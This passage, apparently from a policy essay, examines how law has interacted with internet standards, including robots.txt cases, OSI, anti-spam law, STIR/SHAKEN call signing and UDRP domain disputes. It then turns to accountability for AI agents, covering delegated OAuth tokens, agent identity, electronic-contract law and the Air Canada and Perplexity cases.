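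The code makes it harder for IETF engineers to claim that they are only writing a vocabulary. In Montreal, one participant expected the European Commission to treat the group's standard as binding through the code, while another denied that EU law made any of the work mandatory. The code may also come to cover the new four-company signal, either because the signal follows the grammar of RFC 9309 or because it becomes widely adopted, which could happen even if the IETF never approves it.

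American courts have given robots.txt much less force. The publisher Ziff Davis, which owns PCMag and Mashable, argued that OpenAI broke the law against circumventing technical protections when it ignored the file. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed that claim. The law covers measures that effectively control access to a work, and the judge found that robots.txt does not, comparing it to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. He did not decide whether copying the articles to train a model infringed copyright.

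Two older cases show that such signals can still matter in an American court. In *Field v. Google* (2006), an author sued Google for showing saved copies of his web pages. He knew a simple tag would have prevented this and chose not to use it, so the court found he had given Google an implied licence. In *Healthcare Advocates v. Harding* (2007), the court did treat robots.txt as a protective measure, because the Internet Archive's system used the file to block access to old pages. The people who viewed the pages still won, because the block had failed and they had not broken through it.

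Under the reasoning in *Ziff Davis*, the airline would need a real barrier, such as a login, before it could use the circumvention law against a crawler. That barrier would also stop Alice from reading the timetable without an account.

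## What has law added to internet engineering, and where has it failed?

California required websites to obey a privacy signal that they had been free to ignore. Other attempts by lawmakers to help internet engineers have had mixed results. Governments spent years promoting network protocols that hardly anyone used. A US law against spam did little to stop it. A later one against forged phone numbers led phone companies to sign about half of calls, but did not clearly reduce unwanted calls. Domain name disputes have had a cheap, fast procedure since 1999, although critics think it favours one side.

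### The protocols that governments preferred

OSI lost to TCP/IP despite support from governments and industry. Bucknall and colleagues recount that the European Community, national telephone monopolies and manufacturers such as IBM endorsed it. The United States also adopted a purchasing rule, the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP), which required federal agencies to specify OSI protocols when buying new network products from about August 1990. According to InetDaemon's *OSI Protocol Suite*, the OSI software was not yet finished.

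An IETF proposal had to come with working programs, so its designers found out early which parts failed. The OSI committees tried to complete the specification first, through years of negotiation between national delegations. A committee can't easily reject a delegation's design when nobody has run the alternatives, and adding an option is an easy compromise. OSI's equivalent of TCP came in five classes. American computer makers generally favoured one class and European telephone companies another, so two products could both meet the standard and still fail to connect. The government had to select from these options before an agency could sensibly buy anything, and that selection was the "profile" in GOSIP's name.

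A guaranteed market couldn't solve this because the rule covered what agencies bought, not what they used. Many reportedly bought OSI software and left it switched off. Their staff wanted to reach universities and contractors, who used TCP/IP. In the earlier format table, this is like paying the airline to own format B when everyone it wants to communicate with uses format A. By the early 1990s, many of the committees writing OSI standards were coordinating their work by email over TCP/IP. The US government dropped the requirement in 1995.

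Some engineers who were there think this account blames the committees too much. In *OSI*, a message to an internet history mailing list, Chiappa (2013) calls Russell's (2013) history, *The Internet That Wasn't*, pretty accurate but too focused on the standards process. Chiappa stresses that TCP/IP had a head start, which network effects made hard to overcome. The two explanations are compatible, since TCP/IP got its head start partly by working while committees were still negotiating OSI.

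Government orders also helped TCP/IP. The Defense Department forced ARPANET to switch to it in 1983, and the National Science Foundation required TCP/IP on the academic network it began funding in the mid-1980s. In both cases, the government was paying for the network and chose protocols that already ran. The later federal HTTPS mandate had the same advantages, because it applied to the government's own websites and HTTPS was in wide use by then.

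Engineers could make GOSIP's mistake without government involvement. In 1992, the internet was running short of addresses, and the Internet Architecture Board, the IETF's senior technical committee, picked an OSI protocol called CLNP to replace IP. Crocker (2013), who was on the IETF's steering group at the time, recalls in *OSI* that CLNP had a reasonable chance of winning an open evaluation. Instead, the board's early choice brought to a head participants' frustration with how it used its authority. David Clark gave his speech against kings and presidents a few weeks later. The IETF took the final approval of standards away from the board, and CLNP never replaced IP.

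A few parts of OSI did survive on their merits. One is X.509, the format of the certificates that browsers check today.

### Why the United States has no do-not-email list

Email had the same weakness as IP packets, because a sender could give a false return address. The US Congress tried to curb the resulting spam with the CAN-SPAM Act of December 2003. The act bans false sender information and deceptive subject lines, and requires commercial senders to give a postal address and stop writing to anyone who opts out. It does not require them to get consent first, and it overrode a California law that would have required it.

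Congress also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to plan a do-not-email registry like the popular one for telemarketing calls. The FTC's *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004) advised against creating one. The agency had interviewed more than 80 people, hired three computer scientists and ordered seven internet providers to hand over data on spam before considering three designs.

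- A registry of individual addresses would give spammers a directory of addresses that work. The FTC (2004) warned in its announcement that it would become the "National Do Spam List".
- A registry of whole domains that refuse spam would have no effect, because spammers would ignore it.
- A forwarding service would receive all unsolicited commercial email and pass on only what people had not refused. The FTC feared that this could do devastating damage to the email system.

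None of them could work while senders remained anonymous. Meng Weng Wong, who led the group behind one of the first sender checks, told eWeek that telemarketers honour the do-not-call list because they would get caught otherwise. He thought a list for email would be "more like a do not break into my house list".

The FTC instead proposed first giving industry time to develop and test a way of authenticating senders. If no single standard emerged, the agency could convene a committee to help it choose one and then make that standard compulsory. It would consider a registry only if spam remained a serious problem after that. The FTC held a summit on sender authentication with the National Institute of Standards and Technology in November 2004, and it never had to impose a standard.

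### Three checks on a sender

Engineers eventually produced three complementary checks. Suppose a message reaches Alice with the airline's name in the "From" line.

With the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the airline publishes a list of servers that may send its email, and Alice's mail service checks whether the message came from one of them. With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the airline's server signs each message, and Alice's mail service checks the signature against a key the airline has published.

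A spammer can pass either check and still put the airline's name in the "From" line. SPF looks at a return address that Alice never sees, so he can use his own domain there, and he can sign the message with his own DKIM key. A message passes the third check, DMARC, only if a domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the one in the "From" line. DMARC also lets the airline ask mail services to reject messages that fail and to send the airline reports about them.

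The first versions of SPF and DKIM appeared as RFCs in 2006 and 2007, but many senders did not use them properly for years. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began to require SPF, DKIM and DMARC from anyone sending large volumes of email to their users. Google later reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages. Companies had a reason to comply even without a regulator, because their newsletters could be rejected if they didn't.

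These checks show which domain sent a message, but not whether the message is truthful. A spammer can register a new domain for a few dollars and pass all three. But filters can then identify which domains send spam, and the spammer can no longer use the airline's reputation.

Companies that had an address and a reputation to protect seem to have added unsubscribe links because of the CAN-SPAM Act, but the Act had much less effect on other senders. Of about 1,000 spam messages that FTC staff had examined in 2003, two thirds contained probable false claims, and 84.5% were plainly deceptive or advertised something illegitimate. The people who sent those messages were already ignoring laws against fraud. Spam reached nearly 90% of all email by 2010, according to the security company Symantec, and had fallen to about 47% by 2024, according to Kaspersky, another security company. The two companies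 measure different traffic, and better filters and police action against spammers' networks probably also contributed to the fall.

### Following the money to three banks

Spammers who sell goods have to collect payment, and this turned out to be their weak point. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed spam advertisements for medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software through to delivery. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months, identified the sellers behind them and placed more than a hundred orders. They learned from each card payment which bank had accepted it for the seller.

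One order, which Boing Boing (2011) reproduces from the paper, shows how widely spammers spread their operations. The shop sent the buyer to a payment page on a computer in Turkey. A bank in Baku, Azerbaijan, received the money, and ten days later a package arrived from a supplier in Chennai, India. Police who wanted to stop this sale would have needed help from several countries.

Yet three banks handled the payments for 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study, according to Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011). The researchers' project page at ICIR shows that the Baku bank alone handled payment for more than 60% of their own purchases. A spammer can replace a blocked web address in minutes, but replacing a bank takes paperwork, deposits and often weeks, and few banks want such customers.

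The researchers suggested that card networks could refuse to settle payments to these banks' spam-related accounts. Discover's *How to stop spammers* notes that similar restrictions already applied to some online gambling payments. The parent company of a Latvian bank in the study soon confirmed that it had dropped the customer.

*Priceless* (2012), a follow-up paper by several of the same researchers, studied what happened when brand owners made test purchases and complained to the card networks. The networks could fine the seller's bank, which then often closed the account. Some sellers could no longer take cards at all, and one marketer complained on a forum that Visa was "burning us with napalm". The bank could act on a complaint backed only by a transaction record, without anyone having to learn the spammer's name or prove a case in court.

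Virus Bulletin warned against expecting this to end spam, since spammers had recovered from earlier setbacks and much spam does not sell anything directly. A message that steals Alice's password, for example, needs no merchant account. Payment companies can also cut off people whom no court has found to have broken the law. In December 2010, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks, which had published US diplomatic cables. Because card networks reach further than courts, their mistakes and bad decisions also have wider effects.

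### How phone companies sign a call

The accountability that Wong saw in the phone system did not last. Once people could call cheaply over the internet, a caller could make almost any number appear on the recipient's screen. A scammer could phone Alice about a cancelled flight and make the airline's number appear, or use a number from her neighbourhood so that she would pick up.

In response, engineers in an IETF working group called STIR wrote protocols for signing the caller's number, and two industry bodies wrote SHAKEN, a specification of how phone companies should use them. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, explains how the combined system works. The company that puts the call onto the internet-based phone network adds a signed record of the number and a grade for how much it knows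 about the caller. The record travels with the call to Alice's phone company, which looks up the signer's public key, checks the signature and can use the result when deciding whether to block the call or label it as spam.

| Grade | What the signing company asserts |
|---|---|
| A | It has identified its customer and verified the customer's right to use the number |
| B | It has identified its customer but has not verified the right to the number |
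| C | It can assert neither, often because the call came from abroad |

In 2019 Congress passed the TRACED Act, which required the FCC to make phone companies use STIR/SHAKEN on their internet-based networks. Large companies had to comply by mid-2021. Each company must also file its plan against illegal robocalls (automated calls with a recorded or artificial voice) in an FCC database. Other companies may accept calls only from those listed there, so a company removed from the database can no longer send calls to other companies' networks. *Ringing in Our Fears 2025*, a report by the consumer group PIRG (Murray, Tracy and Mela, 2025), states that the FCC shut out 1,400 violators in 2025.

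### More signatures and about as many robocalls

By August 2026, 54.8% of calls had a signature when they reached the recipient's phone company, the highest share TransNexus has recorded (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026*, 2026). TransNexus sells call-signing software and collects the figures from hundreds of phone companies that use it. Older equipment is a major reason for the missing signatures, because STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based networks. The analytics company TNS (2025) found that 84% of calls among the largest American phone companies were signed and verified in early 2025, but the share was much lower when smaller companies with older networks were involved.

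Robocalls have not declined by a matching amount. The call-blocking company YouMail estimates that Americans received 50 to 55 billion a year over the five years to 2025, including 52.5 billion in 2025 (Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*). The total fell to 48.7 billion for the 12 months to July 2026, but July had the most calls of any month in a year (ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026)).

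These totals include calls that people want, such as pharmacy reminders, but unwanted calls seem to have increased. *Robocalls on the rise, despite efforts to block them* (Kane, 2026) reports PIRG's finding that spam, scam and telemarketing calls rose by more than 15% in 2025. These figures rule out the kind of success that Congress had hoped for, but they can't show that the law had no effect, because nobody knows how many unwanted calls there would have been without it.

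### Why a signed call can still be a scam

A scammer who rents a phone number has the right to use it. If he calls Alice from that number and claims to work for the airline, his phone company can truthfully give the call an A, because the signature covers only the number and not what he says. When the FCC (2025) proposed that phones should also display a verified name, it acknowledged that authentication often does not let people know who is calling.

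Scammers have adapted by looking for real phone numbers, because forging them has become harder, according to the New Hampshire Attorney General's *Attorney General Formella pushes federal government to further crackdown on illegal robocalls* (2026). In December 2025, the FCC (2025) tightened its conditions for internet phone companies that get numbers directly. In November 2026, it barred three Chinese carriers from getting numbers this way, partly on national security grounds (Mack (2026), in *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*).

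Some signatures are also wrong. The SHAKEN specification lets each phone company decide what counts as a customer's right to a number, and the company earns more when it carries more calls. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received robocalls from a forged number, in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. Lingo Telecom signed 3,978 of these calls with an A because its customer had certified that it had a right to the numbers. Lingo later paid $1 million to settle the case.

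Resellers create another gap because the company that signs a call may have sold the service to a reseller and never dealt with the caller. The American Bankers Association and other groups examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or B attestation.

A signature is still somewhat useful to the receiving phone company. In TransNexus' August figures, robocalls made up 1.6% of calls with an A and 7.8% of calls with a C. But the ten companies whose signed calls had the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. To make good use of an A, Alice's phone company must also consider which company gave it.

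The signatures help with this by identifying the company that vouched for a call, which makes the call easier to trace. A small number of phone companies seem to cause most of the trouble. ZipDX, a conferencing company that campaigns against robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed. The FCC's database listed 10,872 phone companies in April 2026, so 25 is about a quarter of one percent. As with the spammers' banks, somebody could act against a small number of companies, but here the other phone companies have kept accepting these carriers' traffic. Consumer advocates described one case to the FCC in which phone companies kept carrying a provider's scam calls after repeated investigations had traced calls back to it.

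### From signing calls to choosing partners

Phone companies have a duty to take reasonable steps against partners that send them a high volume of illegal traffic, but the FCC has mostly let them decide how. In May 2026, the FCC proposed stricter rules. A phone company would have to check the identity, owners and regulatory history of any company before accepting its calls, monitor the traffic and respond to evidence of abuse. The duty would cover all illegal calls, whatever their volume. In September, a group of state attorneys general supported tougher vetting, arguing that some phone companies profit from ignoring illegal calls (Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Pushes FCC to Stop Phone Companies* (2026)).

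Under the proposal, the FCC would also require the industry body that controls signing certificates to investigate complaints and report on them every quarter. The FCC asks whether 10 business days is enough time for the body to act on evidence. The body, STI-GA (2026), says its independence from government helps it respond quickly. It removed and added many companies in 2025, but it did so after FCC enforcement and other orders. A company that loses its right to sign can already appeal to the FCC, unlike a certificate authority removed by browser makers, although no company had appealed by May.

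Stricter vetting would require phone companies to collect copies of identity documents and bank details, and the FCC itself worries that this would create new privacy risks. A duty to prevent every illegal call would also punish honest mistakes, much like the fines in the earlier example on networks that did filter. A cautious company might refuse small or foreign partners whose calls are mostly legitimate.

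The FCC also wants to write the three grades into its rules. ATIS, one of the bodies behind SHAKEN, had warned in a related debate that "standards are not a proxy for regulations". Engineers wrote the grades so that phone companies could exchange information, and left the companies discretion that a dishonest one can exploit. A regulator can remove some of that discretion, but may then have to change its rules whenever the grades change.

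### How a directory became property

The domain name system was supposed to be a directory. Under a 1994 RFC by Jon Postel, who managed the system's central records, a name went to whoever asked for it first, and a registry's only role in a dispute was to give each side the other's contact details.

This conflicted with trademark law, which lets several businesses share a name. Delta Air Lines and the maker of Delta taps can both own the trademark "Delta" because customers won't confuse an airline with a tap maker. Companies in different countries can share a name too. But only one company can hold delta.com, which works worldwide. The directory needed each name to be unique for technical reasons, and this made names scarce.

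Some people registered famous names as domain names to sell them, a practice known as cybersquatting. Dennis Toeppen registered panavision.com and asked the camera company Panavision for $13,000. An American appeals court ruled against him in 1998, but a lawsuit cost far more than $13,000, and it was often unclear which country's courts could hear a case. A better protocol or a clearer specification would not have helped, because the domain name system was working as designed.

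ICANN, which the US government had helped to establish in 1998, adopted the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP) in 1999, building on recommendations from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. The policy works through contracts. Companies need ICANN's accreditation to sell .com names, and to get it they must include the policy in every customer's agreement. Anyone who registers a .com name therefore accepts the procedure, whatever country they live in.

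The trademark owner has to prove that the domain name is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark, that the holder has no right to it or legitimate interest in it, and that the holder both registered it and is using it in bad faith. If somebody registers a misspelling of the airline's name and fills the page with advertisements for its competitors, the airline can file a complaint with an approved provider such as WIPO, which charges $1,500 for a case with one panelist and up to five domain names. The holder has 20 days to reply. The panelist reads the written arguments, normally without a hearing, and can order only that the name be cancelled or transferred. The company that sold the holder the name carries out the order after 10 business days unless the holder has gone to court.

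Because the remedy is limited, panels can leave difficult cases alone. In 2000, the musician Sting lost a complaint over sting.com, partly because "sting" is an ordinary English word and the holder had used it as a nickname. Trademark owners who want damages can sue instead under a 1999 US law that allows up to $100,000 per domain name.

### Does the procedure favour trademark owners?

WIPO received 6,168 domain-name complaints in 2024, close to the record from the year before. That is a large caseload for an arbitration system, but very small compared with the nearly 160 million .com domains. Trademark owners win well over 90% of the cases WIPO's panels decide.

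Critics focus on who chooses the panelists who decide each case. The trademark owner selects the provider, so providers competing for fees have a reason to please trademark owners. In *Fair.com?* (2001), the law professor Michael Geist found that owners won about 83% of cases with a single panelist, whom the provider appoints, but about 60% of cases with three, whom both sides help choose.

This comparison doesn't prove bias. If the trademark owner wants one panelist, the domain holder can insist on three by paying half of the higher fee. Domain holders who do this probably have a valuable name and a good defence, whereas most cybersquatters never reply to the complaint. The high success rate also partly reflects which cases owners choose to file. Assigning cases to providers at random would test for bias much better, and would also remove the incentive.

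The penalties are also one-sided. A domain holder who loses gives up the name, but a trademark owner who dishonestly tries to take a name risks only a finding of "reverse domain name hijacking", which carries no fine. A small business may give up a name it is entitled to because going to court would cost more than the name is worth.

### What the more effective rules had in common

How well each rule worked depended largely on how easily people could evade it. The card networks' contracts did more against some spammers than the spam law did.

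| Rule | Who had to act | What they had to do | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOSIP | Federal agencies | Buy OSI products | Leave them unused |
| CAN-SPAM Act | Senders of commercial email | Give their real identity and accept opt-outs | Stay anonymous |
| Card network rules | Sellers' banks | Stop handling illegal sales | Disguise the seller's business and risk a fine |
| TRACED Act | Phone companies | Sign calls | Give an A to any customer who pays |
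| UDRP | Sellers of domain names | Carry out panels' decisions | None that is easy, because ICANN can end their accreditation |

Banks and sellers of domain names could stop the harm themselves, and each had a contract too valuable to lose. Neither had to adopt a technology that lawmakers had chosen, whereas GOSIP required agencies to buy one whose benefits depended on people the rule didn't cover.

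The TRACED Act falls between these cases. Congress named a particular technology, but one that engineers had already built, and it has made forging phone numbers harder. But a phone company could meet its duty to sign calls while the calls remained just as harmful. The FCC's newer proposals target the harm and so would require phone companies to judge their business partners, which is far harder to check than whether a call is signed.

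Waiting for engineers can also cause long delays. The FTC was right that a registry would fail without authentication, and it avoided picking the wrong standard by not choosing one in 2004. But almost 20 years passed before Google and Yahoo required senders to use the authentication checks that engineers developed. A deadline that let large mail services choose their own method might have achieved this sooner.

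Call signing is probably the closest precedent for AI agents that prove their identity with a signature. Alice's agent could use a valid signature to identify the company that vouches for an agent offering her a cheap flight, but not to confirm that the flight exists. A company that earns money from every agent it vouches for would have the same reason as Lingo not to check.

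## Who answers for what an AI agent does?

If the cheap flight turns out not to exist, Alice will want her money back. Knowing which company vouched for the seller's agent is a start, but she also needs to know which agent took the money, whom it was working for, what it had permission to do and who has to pay. People often use the word "accountability" for all of these questions, but each needs a different kind of evidence.

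| Question | What can answer it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | A digital signature on its request | Somebody may have stolen the key |
| For whom? | A record tying the key to a person or company | Whoever made the record may not have checked |
| With what permission? | A signed list of what the agent may do | The person who granted it may have had no right to |
| Who pays? | A contract, a statute or a court | The law may be unsettled, or the loser bankrupt |

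Cryptography can supply evidence about the agent, its user and its permission. That evidence is useful to Alice only if somebody reliable has linked the key to a person or company she can sue, and even then it doesn't settle who has to pay.

### How permission passes from one agent to another

Suppose Alice's agent hires another company's booking agent to buy the ticket. Alice first authorises her own agent through OAuth, the login standard that many MCP servers have implemented badly. She signs in to the airline and approves a list of permissions, and the airline then issues a token, a digital pass that the agent attaches to its later requests. Anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it, so a careful airline also ties the token to a key that only Alice's agent holds.

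If her agent gave its own token to the booking agent, the booking agent could read her past trips or buy a second ticket. Token exchange, an OAuth extension the IETF published in 2020, lets her agent request a more limited token from the airline's server to pass on instead.

| | Token for Alice's agent | Token for the booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| **On whose behalf** | Alice | Alice |
| **Who may use it** | Alice's agent | The booking agent |
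| **Permission** | See trips, search for and buy flights | Buy one flight to Los Angeles |
| **Spending limit** | $400 | $380 |
| **Valid for** | 24 hours | 10 minutes |

If the booking agent makes a mistake, or somebody steals its token, Alice can now lose at most $380. Engineers call this narrowing of rights "attenuation". One participant at an IETF meeting in July 2026 pointed out that it can also involve adding rights, because the next agent may need them for its smaller task. For example, the booking agent might have a trade account that lets it hold a seat for a day, which Alice couldn't do herself.

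When the booking agent buys the ticket, it signs the request with its operator's private key. An IETF group is writing a standard for such signatures, aimed at all automated visitors to websites. The request includes a web address where the operator publishes the matching public key, which the airline uses to check the signature. A valid signature shows that the request came from someone with the operator's private key, and that nobody has altered the signed parts. It doesn't show which of the operator's thousands of customers the agent was serving, so the airline still needs the token for that.

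Alice may then change her mind and cancel the token. Many services check a token without contacting the server that issued it, which is faster, but they don't find out when a user cancels. If a token lasts an hour and Alice cancels it after 10 minutes, such a service will accept it for another 50. Cancelling her own agent's token may not cancel the booking agent's token either, unless somebody passes the cancellation on. Engineers at the July meeting used the example of a business traveller who says "cancel the hotel, keep the flight". That instruction has to reach the right agent, possibly several companies away, and stop only part of the work. One participant remarked that a session is easy to start but hard to revoke, especially if the agent is no longer available.

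Finally, if Alice's agent, the booking agent and the airline each log the token, the request and the time, an investigator can compare the three logs to see where the purchase went wrong. But a different company holds each log, and the company at fault has the least reason to keep a good one.

Longer chains of delegation are less settled. Token exchange can record the earlier agents in a chain, but under the standard, services should not use those names when deciding whether to allow a request. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, notes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology treats delegation from agent A to B to C as an open question. The chain in Alice's case also works only because one airline's server issued both tokens. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, point out that an OAuth token is specific to one service, so it can't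 link what an agent did at the airline with what it did at a hotel. It also can't by itself link sub-agents to the agent that created them.

### Who vouches for the key?

Chan and colleagues want to fill such gaps with what they call agent infrastructure: technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how agents interact with the world. They compare training a model to behave well to training drivers, and agent infrastructure to traffic lights and speed cameras. Some of the systems they propose would attribute actions to agents and people, some would shape how agents interact with each other, and others would detect and remedy harm.

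They propose three components for attribution. *Identity binding* checks the legal identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or its actions. *Certification* provides claims about an agent that others can verify, such as which tools it can use or how much it may do without human approval. An *agent ID* identifies one running copy of an agent and can include its certificates and the identity bound to it. A million people might use the same agent software, so the ID has to belong to the copy to show which one bought Alice's ticket.

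Chan and colleagues liken identity binding to licence plates. A plate helps the police because a registry links it to a driver. A key without a registry is more like a homemade plate, which lets the police recognise the car again but not find out whom to fine. Identity binding also makes it harder for one person to pose as many. They cite a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by making artificial music and playing it through fake accounts.

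A bank or a sign-in provider such as Google could do the necessary checking, since it already knows who many of its users are. But a company that sells its approval may not check carefully, as happened when phone companies gave their best grade to forged calls. Chan and colleagues give a similar example in TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, often without making any checks. They cite research from 2009 finding that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. Dishonest sites probably had the most to gain from buying it.

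Agent IDs, too, are useful only if others recognise them. Chan and colleagues contrast them with oversight layers, which let a person stop an agent's action, and rollbacks, which undo one. A company can benefit from either even if nobody else adopts it. Yet *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as less mature. One difficulty may be that some rollbacks need another party's agreement. A company can undo changes to its own files, but Alice can't undo a ticket purchase unless the airline agrees.

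### Credentials expire before claims do

The July meeting in Vienna was about whether the IETF should form a working group on communication between agents. In non-binding shows of hands, participants favoured forming one by 154 to 51, but rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38. The proposal left identity to existing groups, including the OAuth group and WIMSE, which works on identifying running software.

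The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) record an objection to this plan, which mentioned audits. One participant argued that an audit is worth building only if it can identify who was responsible for an agent's actions. The groups handling identity produce "runtime credentials, not a durable owner", the participant said, and those credentials expire. The participant asked whether the IETF would treat lasting ownership as a gap or assume that somebody else was dealing with it. Another asked about ways to record an agent's owner to assign legal liability, and mentioned that the American Bar Association was interested. The minutes don't record an answer to either question.

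The objection matters because short-lived credentials are otherwise good practice. Suppose the booking agent's token lasts 10 minutes and its operator replaces its keys every week. A month later, Alice learns at the airport that she has no seat. The airline's log contains a valid signature, but the operator no longer publishes the key needed to check it and may have gone out of business.

Engineers could solve part of this with a permanent record of who controlled each key and when. Public certificate logs are large records of this kind that already work for websites. But somebody would have to decide how long to keep the record, who may read it and what happens to an operator that gives a false name. To choose a sensible retention period, engineers need to know how long the law gives Alice to sue.

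NIST has been working on the same problem for organisations that use agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from February, it asks whether the details attached to an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and how to issue, update and revoke the agent's keys. The planned project would trace an agent's actions to the person who delegated the permission, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. In a later post, NIST argues that identity systems have had many of these difficulties for decades, and that developers should build on existing standards.

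That advice became a series, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October. NIST can influence what companies buy and build through its guidance, but it cannot make a booking company abroad keep its records. In August, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the US government itself had no unified way to establish agents' identities across its agencies, as reported in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

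### The case against identifying every agent

A permanent record of whose agent did what would also record details of people's lives. Flanagan (2026) wrote about this in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* after the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, which included a session on tracing delegation between agents. A browsing history might show that someone visited several airline websites, while her instructions to an agent might show that she needs a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out.

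No single company needs all of that, but an identifier that stays the same from site to site would let companies combine their records to assemble it. Flanagan points out that a service can often check that an agent has permission without learning who gave it. The airline needs to know that somebody will pay for the seat and who will sit in it, but a site that only answers a question about baggage doesn't need to know either.

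Chan and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that less anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers, and that attackers could use IDs to pick out valuable targets. Among other things, they suggest that a trusted intermediary hold the identity and reveal it only when needed, much as an internet provider can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. However, the intermediary's database would be an attractive target for thieves.

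*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace an agent to the account running it without universal registration. Someone investigating a troublesome agent puts a distinctive piece of text, called a canary, where the agent will read it. The company that supplies the agent then searches its records for the canary to find the account. Simple canaries gave near-perfect detection when nobody was trying to evade them. For operators who filter or rewrite what their agents read, the researchers designed canaries that depend on meaning instead of exact words, so that removing them also spoils the agent's work.

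This seems to protect privacy better than a public ID on every request, because most people's agents would never be traced. It requires a supplier that keeps records and is willing to search them. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer has no such supplier.

### Contracts made by software

US law covered contracts made by software long before today's AI agents existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as an automated program that acts without a person reviewing each action. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew of their actions or the resulting terms. So neither Alice nor the airline can escape a sale just because only machines took part. The official comments describe the program as a tool and treat its user as responsible for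 the results. They also raise the possibility that AI might one day act autonomously, and leave courts to adapt the definition.

Section 14 settles whether the contract can exist, but not whether Alice gets a refund for the wrong Friday. Another section lets a person undo some mistakes she makes while dealing with the other side's program, if the program gave her no chance to correct them. That probably doesn't help Alice, because her own agent misread her and she had a confirmation screen. She would likely owe the airline for the ticket and have to seek the $380 from the company that supplied her agent, whose terms of service may well exclude such claims.

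The position is different if the *airline's* software makes the mistake. In 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page on the site said the airline did not give this discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. It argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

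The ruling came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and doesn't bind other courts. Responsibility was also easy to trace, because the case involved only one airline, one website and one chatbot. If the booking agent makes up a fare and Alice's agent relies on it, the false statement comes from a company Alice may never have heard of, not from the airline.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that protocols won't close this gap. A protocol can show that an agent existed and had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it, under what legal authority it acted or whether somebody validly granted that authority. Suppose an office assistant is allowed to spend up to $1,000 of her employer's money, but the software lets her give an agent a token for $10,000. Every signature on the resulting purchase is valid, but the employer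 can still dispute the purchase. Whether the employer has to pay may depend on whether the seller reasonably believed the assistant had authority, which a signature can't prove.

They propose registering each AI system to an identified legal person and attaching legal terms that software checks before the agent acts. They call such infrastructure a precondition for the legal and economic system to keep functioning once machines take part in it. That seems too strong, since an ordinary tribunal dealt with Air Canada's chatbot without it. But the tribunal took until February 2024 to decide a claim over a flight from November 2022, which may be too slow for agents that can make thousands of purchases in an afternoon.

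Blycha and colleagues are more convincing when they describe liability as unsettled. Courts have not decided whether a company that deploys an agent should be strictly liable, meaning that it pays for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability without good ways to trace and insure the risk could deter companies from using agents at all. Suppliers may also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a US court allowed a claim against a company that sold AI screening of job applicants to proceed on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent.

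### Amazon against Perplexity

A user can allow her agent to use a website even if the site's owner objects. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

On 9 March 2026, a district judge found "strong evidence" of unauthorised access and ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon's systems, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). She relied on *Power Ventures*, a case in which users' permission did not protect a company that kept using Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Courts suspended the order during the appeal, so it never took effect, according to *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026).

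On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the order. The court concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon, because the assistant "is a tool, not a person". It based this on how the assistant works. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's description of an assistant that takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

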